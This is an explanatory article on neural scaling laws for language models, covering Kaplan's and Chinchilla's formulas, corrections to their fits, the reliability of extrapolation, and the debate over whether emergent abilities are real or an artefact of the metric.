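# Neural scaling laws and their use in forecasting: Kaplan, Chinchilla and their limits

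## How loss falls with scale, and why the line was extended

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computation used to train it. Researchers found by measurement that, over a wide range, each tenfold increase in one of these quantities cuts the error by roughly the same percentage. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use the formulas to decide how big a model to build and how long to train it, and forecasters have used them to estimate how models far larger than any yet built would perform. The formulas predict how badly a model guesses text, but relating that error to what the model can do is a separate and harder problem.

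### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers usually measure error with cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3 nats on that token, and at one in two the loss is 0.7 nats. A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, which is impossible because human writing is not fully predictable.

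In the formulas, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. They are related by C ≈ 6ND. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Researchers often measure compute in petaflop-days (a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), and GPT-3 took about 3,600 of them.

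A power law is a relation of the form

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, A a constant and α the exponent. Multiplying C by ten always divides L by the same number, whatever the starting point. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Anyone with a ruler can extend such a line. Since real loss cannot fall to zero, many fits add a constant floor, the irreducible loss, and then only the part of the loss above the floor forms a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets out this algebra and cautions that slopes differ from one experimental regime to another, so that a scaling law is a local description of data and has no standing as a theorem.

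### The first broad measurements

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, ran the first broad test. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) covered machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team took random subsets of each training set, each about twice the size of the last, searched for the best model for each subset, and plotted its error against the amount of data. The work took about 50 years of processor time.

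Error followed a power law in every domain, but it fell more slowly than most earlier theory predicted. That theory gave exponents of −0.5 or −1, while the measured exponents mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Language was at the slow end, with −0.066 for models that predict words. Halving the error at that exponent takes about 39,000 times the data, compared with four times at −0.5.

Better architectures moved the line down without making it steeper. Two quite different recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, had almost the same exponent when predicting words. Hestness and colleagues looked for something that would change the slope and found nothing.

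They also sketched the learning curve as three regions. With very little data, a model can only guess, and their image classifiers did no better than chance below about 25 pictures per category. In the power-law region that follows, each new example helps by a predictable amount. Finally, the curve flattens at an irreducible error caused by randomness in the data and mistakes such as wrong labels. The team reached this last region only on toy problems; they only expected it in real applications.

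When the language models' losses drifted above the line on larger datasets, the team took it as a sign of poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. A scaling law of this kind describes the best result that careful engineers can get, so a larger run may miss the line if it is poorly tuned.

### Kaplan's three laws

The work that made scaling laws famous came out of OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of network that nearly all later language models use, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They varied one quantity at a time while keeping the other two large enough not to get in the way. Each quantity gave its own power law:

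$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = (D_c/D)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = (C_c/C)^{0.050}$$

The fitted constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast the predicted loss falls with scale.

| Quantity | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Range behind the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 0.84 of the former value | 768 to 1.5 billion |
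| Training tokens (D) | 0.095 | 0.80 | 22 million to 23 billion |
| Compute (C) | 0.050 | 0.89 | about eight orders of magnitude |

The compute law assumes the best split of each compute budget between parameters and tokens, which the team worked out separately. The data law has the least evidence of the three, covering about three orders of magnitude in dataset size (D), compared with six in parameter count (N).

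Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape had little effect on its loss. When they held the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Forecasters could therefore ignore most design choices and look at size alone.

The exponents are small, so loss falls slowly with scale. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes an increase in compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million. Each further 11% reduction in loss costs ten times as much as the one before, even though the line looks like steady progress on logarithmic axes.

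### Extending the line

Researchers were making forecasts from these curves before Kaplan's work appeared. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) collected accuracy targets from experts and extended the curves to estimate what reaching them would require. The estimates were 33 to 971 times more data than the leading systems of the day used, and models 6.6 to 456 times larger. Training would have taken decades to centuries on existing machines. The paper predicted models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and GPT-3 reached that size the following year. A weakness of the method was that the language targets were close to estimates of the entropy of English, its built-in unpredictability, and the paper extended a straight line to them even though its own sketch shows the curve bending in that region.

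Kaplan's trends in parameters and compute covered six to eight orders of magnitude with no visible bend, which made extrapolation much more tempting. Extending them by another two or three orders looked like a modest step. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested this with eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, plus six much smaller ones. The power law in compute continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

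In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of curve outside text, for images, video, paired images and captions, and mathematical problems. They added a floor, the irreducible loss, which Kaplan's formulas lacked. They interpreted it as an estimate of the entropy of the data, and the rest of the loss as a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. They could estimate the floor for small images but not for language, because even GPT-3's curve had not bent enough to show where it would level off.

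The best-known successful forecast was of GPT-4's final loss. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the final loss matched the prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data.

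OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's ability to solve the short Python programming problems in HumanEval, measured by the pass rate, or the share of attempts that work. It found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power law in compute, and it predicted GPT-4's results from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

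That result is impressive, but its scope is narrow. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so the fit used only problems that every model in it had solved at least once in many tries. The method therefore could not cover problems that the small models never solved. OpenAI noted that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task where smaller models had been getting worse with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The loss forecast also covered only one company's training recipe, because the small models used the same training methods as the large one, on systems that OpenAI had built to behave predictably across sizes. Outsiders could not repeat the forecast because the report gives neither the size nor the compute of GPT-4.

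### Explanations of the power law

A line that has held for eight orders of magnitude may hold for two more, but there would be more reason to expect this if a theory explained why the line holds. Kaplan and colleagues said that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which chemists used long before anyone could derive it from the motion of molecules. Researchers have now proposed several derivations, which give different explanations of where the power law comes from.

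One family of explanations starts from the data. Language is full of power laws, the most famous being the one for word frequency. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses power laws in text to predict how fast loss falls with more data, with no adjustable parameters. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). With D training tokens, correlations weaker than about D^(−1/2) can't be distinguished from chance fluctuations, so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance that grows as D^(1/(2β)). Longer context also makes the next token easier to guess, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as n^(−γ). The loss above the floor should therefore fall as D^(−γ/(2β)), and both β and γ can be estimated for a given body of text. The predicted slopes matched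 those of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. These datasets are tiny by commercial standards, and the derivation assumes that a network learns short-range patterns quickly, which Cagnetta and colleagues do not expect of shallow networks.

Some evidence also suggests that loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) built a random graph of about 8,000 points, joining each pair with the same small probability. They generated sequences from random walks on the graph and trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next step. Neither the graph nor the walks have power-law structure, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and these fitted far better than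 exponential curves did.

This undercuts the claim that power laws in the loss must come from power laws in the data. It does not refute Cagnetta's account of language, where the data do have such structure. Part of the result is also less strange than it sounds, because the excess loss of a program that only counted how often each step follows another would fall in proportion to 1/D, which is a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues also point out that leaving out the floor, as Kaplan's formulas do, can make an exponent look less than half its true size, because a straight line drawn through a flattening curve is too shallow.

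A third group of researchers, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), seeks an explanation in the network itself. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, they argue that training is slowed by softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The network needs large scores to put nearly all the probability on one option. If β is the size of those scores (unrelated to the β above), the loss falls as 1/β, so the push to increase β weakens as 1/β². As a result, the scores grow as the cube root of training time and the loss shrinks as the inverse cube root. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, scores grew at about this rate in some of the attention layers, which select the earlier tokens to draw on, but not in the final output layer. An exponent of 1/3 is far above Kaplan's 0.095 for data, but Kaplan's fit had no floor, and later fits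 that include one give values near 0.3.

To explain why loss falls with model size, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that networks store many more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with each other, and that this interference shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* adds a similar term for depth, and the sum of the two terms accounts for Kaplan's finding that a model's shape has little effect on its loss. The best ratio of width to depth is about 70, but any ratio from 30 to 180 raises the reducible part of the loss by less than 5%.

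The disagreement matters for forecasting. If the statistics of text set the slope, a different body of text should have a different slope. If softmax sets it, only a change of architecture should alter it, and Liu concludes that models need additional training steps on good, varied data more than they need new text. Each of these accounts fits some measurements well, but none has yet settled the matter.

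### Where Kaplan's lines cross

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their own data, but they showed that their formulas must eventually fail and estimated where. They calculated that most of a growing compute budget, C, should go into a larger model, so the number of training tokens grows only as about C^0.26. Under the data law, the loss can then fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but the compute law has it falling as C^(−0.050). The compute law's curve is steeper, so it must eventually cross below the data law's, and beyond that point it predicts a lower loss than the available data allow.

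*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, with a loss of 1.7 nats per token. Each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way. The paper described this point as many orders of magnitude away. That same year, GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop-days, within a factor of three of the compute figure. The halving example above also goes past the crossing, since Kaplan's compute law gives a loss of about 2.7 nats at one petaflop-day, and halving that would take a million petaflop-days, a hundred times the compute at which the law must fail.

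Kaplan's team conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy of language. Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in image models and pointed out that it was unavoidable, because two straight lines with different slopes always meet. They guessed, but did not test, that larger models learn more efficiently from each token until the compute curve bends and merges with the data curve.

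The crossing comes so early because Kaplan's rule gives little of the compute budget to data. If tokens grew as the square root of compute and the other numbers stayed the same, the data law would allow the loss to fall as C^(−0.048), nearly parallel to the compute law, and the crossing would lie far beyond attainable levels of compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in the Chinchilla experiments that tokens should grow at about that rate.

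## Kaplan and Chinchilla on model size against data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text, because C ≈ 6ND fixes only the product of parameters and tokens. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal. The two best-known studies of this split gave very different answers, and developers followed the wrong one for two years.

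### Kaplan's allocation rule

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the best split in two ways. They looked at which model size reached the lowest loss for each amount of compute in their own runs, and they also derived the split from a formula for the course of training:

$$L(N,S) = (N_c/N)^{0.077} + (S_c/S)^{0.76}$$

Here S is the number of training steps. At each step, the network processes a batch of text and training adjusts the parameters once. Doubling the steps cuts the second term by 41%, while doubling the parameters cuts the first by only 5%. A shortage of steps is therefore cheap to fix, and most of any further compute should go into a larger model. The number of steps should hardly grow at all, as C^0.03. Batches should grow as C^0.24, because larger batches become useful as the loss falls. The number of tokens is the product of steps and batch size, which gives the rule

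$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \quad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

With ten times the compute, the model should then be about 5.4 times as large and be trained on 1.9 times the data. With a thousand times the compute, it should be about 155 times as large but be trained on only 6.5 times the data. The team wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

Developers accordingly made models larger without training them on more data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

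### Chinchilla's three methods

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

For the first method, they trained each model size for four lengths of time, then noted which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. For the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so a plot of loss against size forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and tracked how its lowest point moved as compute increased.

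For the third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

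$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{opt} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The first equation means that, at the optimum, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1% more data. If α and β are equal, the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so their ratio stays constant.

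| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along the training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan's rule, for comparison | 0.73 | 0.27 |

On the first estimate, ten times the compute calls for a model 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion training tokens, more than ten times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

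### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher's training took 5.76 × 10²³ operations. For that budget, the three methods gave an optimal model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind built Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

Chinchilla, the smaller model, outperformed Gopher on almost all tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, with Chinchilla ahead in 51 subjects and behind in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad benchmark, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted on average that the best model of June 2023 would score 63.4% on MMLU. Chinchilla exceeded that score more than a year early.

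The two models differed in more than size and the amount of training data. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which lowers the loss by itself, and DeepMind slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of training text. The comparison also included only two runs at this scale. Even so, the result is hard to explain if Kaplan's rule was right, because under that rule a model four times smaller would have been a poor use of the same compute.

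Compute-optimal training minimizes only training compute. Smaller models also take less compute to run, so developers often train small and medium-sized models on far more text than the formula recommends. The optimum matters most for the largest models.

### What was wrong with the third method

The third method's exponents look close to the others, but they lead to quite different advice at large scale. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, investigated the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind had not released its data, so they recovered data for 240 usable runs from a published figure, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then refitted the same formula.

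They found two faults. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped before it had found the best coefficients. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting numbers were so small that they met the program's stopping criterion too soon. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this.

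The same fault made the paper's confidence intervals too narrow. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of N. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. DeepMind had estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, but each refit also stopped early, close to its starting point. The corrected exponent, 0.513 with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, agrees with the first two methods.

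The effect is clear at Gopher's budget. C/6 is 9.6 × 10²², and the printed coefficients give

$$N_{opt} = 1.34 \times (9.6 \times 10^{22})^{0.452} \approx 32 \text{ billion}$$

while the corrected coefficients give

$$N_{opt} = 0.120 \times (9.6 \times 10^{22})^{0.513} \approx 72 \text{ billion}$$

Dividing C/6 by each result gives the number of tokens.

| Coefficients | E | A | B | α | β | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter |
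|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| The same, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 2085.4 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The corrected optimum almost exactly matches the model DeepMind built. The early stop accounts for more of the gap than rounding does.

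The corrected formula also implies that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 nats to its loss and its limited data adds 0.13, while for Chinchilla both terms are about 0.08. The total difference is only 0.026 nats, or 1.3% of the loss, but a model with a better balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half the compute.

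Near the optimum, the loss hardly changes with the split between parameters and data. By the corrected formula, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens would have a loss just 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same compute, although the best split could match that model's loss with about a fifth less compute. Because the loss varies so little, small errors in measuring it can move the estimated optimum a long way.

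The second method has a related weakness. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it gives a slightly wrong answer even on perfect simulated data. Unless α and β are equal, the valley is lopsided, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is not the lowest point of the valley. With DeepMind's formula the error is only a few percent. But on the runs that Meta published for its Llama 3 models, the second method gave a token count about 60% higher than the third, which would waste 6.5% of the compute at the scale of Meta's largest model. Most of that error came from the choice of test runs, many of which were not centred on the valley. Once Czech and colleagues removed the badly placed runs, the two methods nearly agreed.

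### Why Kaplan's answer differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, and much of the final improvement comes as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for nearly all their runs, spread over about 130 billion tokens, and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann's team argued that this distorted the comparison between model size and data. They also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

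Two later papers tested the explanation, and both rejected it as the main cause. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's N leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers the network can process. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they are about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters.

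Counting only non-embedding parameters makes small models appear to grow faster than they do. According to Pearce and Song's fit to DeepMind's model sizes, a model with one million non-embedding parameters has 5.7 million in total, and a model with one billion has 1.05 billion. Kaplan's N therefore rises by a factor of 1,000 between the two, while the full count rises by a factor of about 180. Pearce and Song used the corrected Chinchilla formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, and counted parameters and compute in Kaplan's way. They got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's own unrounded coefficients, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The relation only approximated a power law at these sizes, but closely enough to be mistaken for a true one.

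Pearce and Song also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's type of learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's raised it only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas under Hoffmann's explanation it should have fallen.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found several causes. They reproduced Kaplan's experiment with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected one choice at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. Their starting point was Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, since the published 0.73 already includes an adjustment for batch size. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

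| Training setup | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's experiment | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's final numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out underestimates compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the entire best training run for some small ones. Those models needed extra text to get past it, so the best amount of data looked too high for small models and seemed to grow too slowly. The batch size of half a million tokens was also too large for small models, leaving them only a few hundred training steps.

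After these corrections, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed between 14 and 16 across the whole range. In the reproduction of Kaplan's setup, it had varied from 8 to 1,536. The last correction used a constant learning rate after warmup, so Chinchilla's rule can't depend on careful learning-rate decay, although decay did lower the loss.

The two explanations overlap, because Kaplan's models used one table as both the input embedding and the output layer. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting parameters at small scale, whereas Porian and colleagues attribute 0.13 of a total fall of 0.34 to counting and the rest mainly to warmup and tuning. Porian and colleagues made their corrections in only one order, and the shares might differ in another.

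Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give more support to tuning. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. All six ways of counting parameters they tried worked reasonably well, and tuning made far more difference. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 a law appeared, and with 256 it became accurate. This counts only partly against Pearce and Song, because Lourie's team measured how well the law predicted loss, and a law can predict loss well but still be wrong about the best model size. The same distinction applies to learning-rate decay, which hardly changed Porian's exponent but cut the error of Lourie's loss predictions by 98%.

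In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed the wider literature and warned that the choice of equation, training setup or fitting method can change a study's conclusions, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Predicting larger runs

Chinchilla's formula became the standard way to predict loss and to divide compute between model size and data. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested it at Meta on a published set of 404 training runs. They grouped the runs by ratio of tokens to parameters, set aside the eight that used the most compute at each of 14 ratios, and fitted the formula to the rest. Its predictions for the runs they had set aside were off by 2.34% on average. The error was 3.47% between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, where the formula should be most useful.

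Even these small errors matter, because loss varies little between good and bad models. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 1.3% below Gopher's, so an error of 2 or 3% could hide the whole effect of dividing a compute budget badly between model size and data.

Longer extrapolations were less accurate. On Meta's own set of 134 runs, the formula's average error was 0.81% for models within the fitted range. For three runs with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the set, the average error was 5.17%, and it rose to 14.63% when the team fitted the formula only to the runs that used the least compute. The formula had explained more than 99% of the variation within the fitted range, so a good fit there did not guarantee an accurate forecast beyond it.

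Videau and colleagues traced the problem to the plus sign between the terms for parameters and data. If the terms simply add, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their measurements, large models gained more. They therefore raised the sum to a power k:

$$L - E = \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

With k between 0.31 and 0.45, the average error on the 112 expensive runs fell from 2.34% to 0.60%, and the error on the three distant runs fell from 5.17% to 0.70%. The change made little difference on DeepMind's original measurements, where the best k was closer to 1, so the size of the problem depends on the data and the training setup.

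A simpler method, fitting a separate power law with a floor for each ratio of tokens to parameters, also forecast well, with an average error of 0.99%. A company that keeps one recipe and only adds compute may need nothing more elaborate, which is consistent with OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's loss. But the company couldn't use such a curve to find out whether another ratio would be better.

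The floor, E, is harder to estimate. Fitted to Meta's runs, the old formula put it at 1.75 and the new one at 1.14. A low floor with a slowly falling curve looks much like a high floor with a faster one, and none of the runs came close enough to the floor to distinguish them. Epoch AI's correction also changed the estimated distance to the floor. Chinchilla was 0.23 nats above it by the original coefficients and 0.16 by the corrected ones, which reduces the loss that further scaling could remove by almost a third.

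Lourie and colleagues found that the floor varied widely even when the formula and the recipe stayed the same. They fitted the formula several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther away, where the prediction depends mostly on the floor. Assumptions about the floor can therefore reverse a conclusion. The team compared two places to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. With the same measurements, one design stayed ahead at every scale if both had the same floor, but the other eventually overtook it if each had its own.

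### Changing the recipe

Zhao and Ren point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) that even a perfectly measured exponent applies to only one family of models. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also varies. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which better data lowered the best ratio.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report changes to architecture and training that make the loss curve steeper. Researchers had long thought that a better architecture only shifts the curve down, as Hestness and colleagues found in 2017. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues began training with a shallower network and, partway through, copied its middle layers to make it deeper. They also normalized the signal between groups of layers and added back the output of the early layers. To reach the same loss,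 a standard Transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰. This advantage would have stayed constant if the changes had only shifted the curve down.

The team tuned each design separately and found that the standard Transformer did best with 5 tokens per parameter and the growing one with 7 or 8, both well below Chinchilla's 20. Tuning also affected the exponent. When the team tested the normalization change alone, with settings tuned for the standard network, it no longer improved the exponent.

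Chen and colleagues then trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit. Its loss was slightly below the prediction, and they estimated its advantage over a standard Transformer at 1.8 times. They project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ operations, but that is nearly four orders of magnitude more compute than their largest run used, and the calculation assumes that both designs have the same loss floor.

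## Whether emergent abilities are sudden or an effect of the metric

Very few tokens in a large body of text depend on a skill such as adding three-digit numbers, so a model's average loss is a poor measure of that skill. On some tests, scores stayed at chance while models grew by orders of magnitude and then rose steeply, even though the loss fell smoothly throughout. Researchers disagree about how much of the sudden rise comes from the models and how much from the way the tests are scored.

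### Jumps that smaller models did not foretell

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10²² operations of training compute, where the score rose sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models also rose sharply, but at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. On the MMLU exam questions, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the largest GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models did far better.

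Curves like these can't be extrapolated reliably, because a line drawn through scores at chance predicts more scores at chance. This can mislead experts, as it did with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, without the changes OpenAI had suggested. Wei and colleagues warned that harmful behaviour could appear in the same way.

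The model size at which performance jumps also depends on how the model is built and trained. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

### The argument from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. Suppose that the loss per token, L, falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a token right, p = e^(−L), then rises smoothly too. If an answer has k tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, and if errors are independent, then

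$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^k = e^{-kL}$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability per token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first two rows, the number of wrong tokens falls by a factor of five while accuracy rises by a factor of about 360. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on about nine out of ten tests of 100 questions, so it appears to have no ability. The paper acknowledges that errors are not really independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves. This assumption is also consistent with OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4, since it gives −log(accuracy) = kL, which should fall as smoothly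 as the loss.

Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way. A question counts as correct when the model gives the right option the highest probability, so the score switches from 0 to 1 when that option's probability passes that of every other option, even if it rose gradually. The Brier score is a smoother alternative. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

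Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by asking GPT-3 models of different sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When answers were four or five digits long, accuracy jumped as model size increased. The same outputs improved smoothly when the team counted the tokens it would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. With more test questions, the team found that even the smallest models scored above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. OpenAI offered only four model sizes at the time, which is few for judging whether a curve is smooth.

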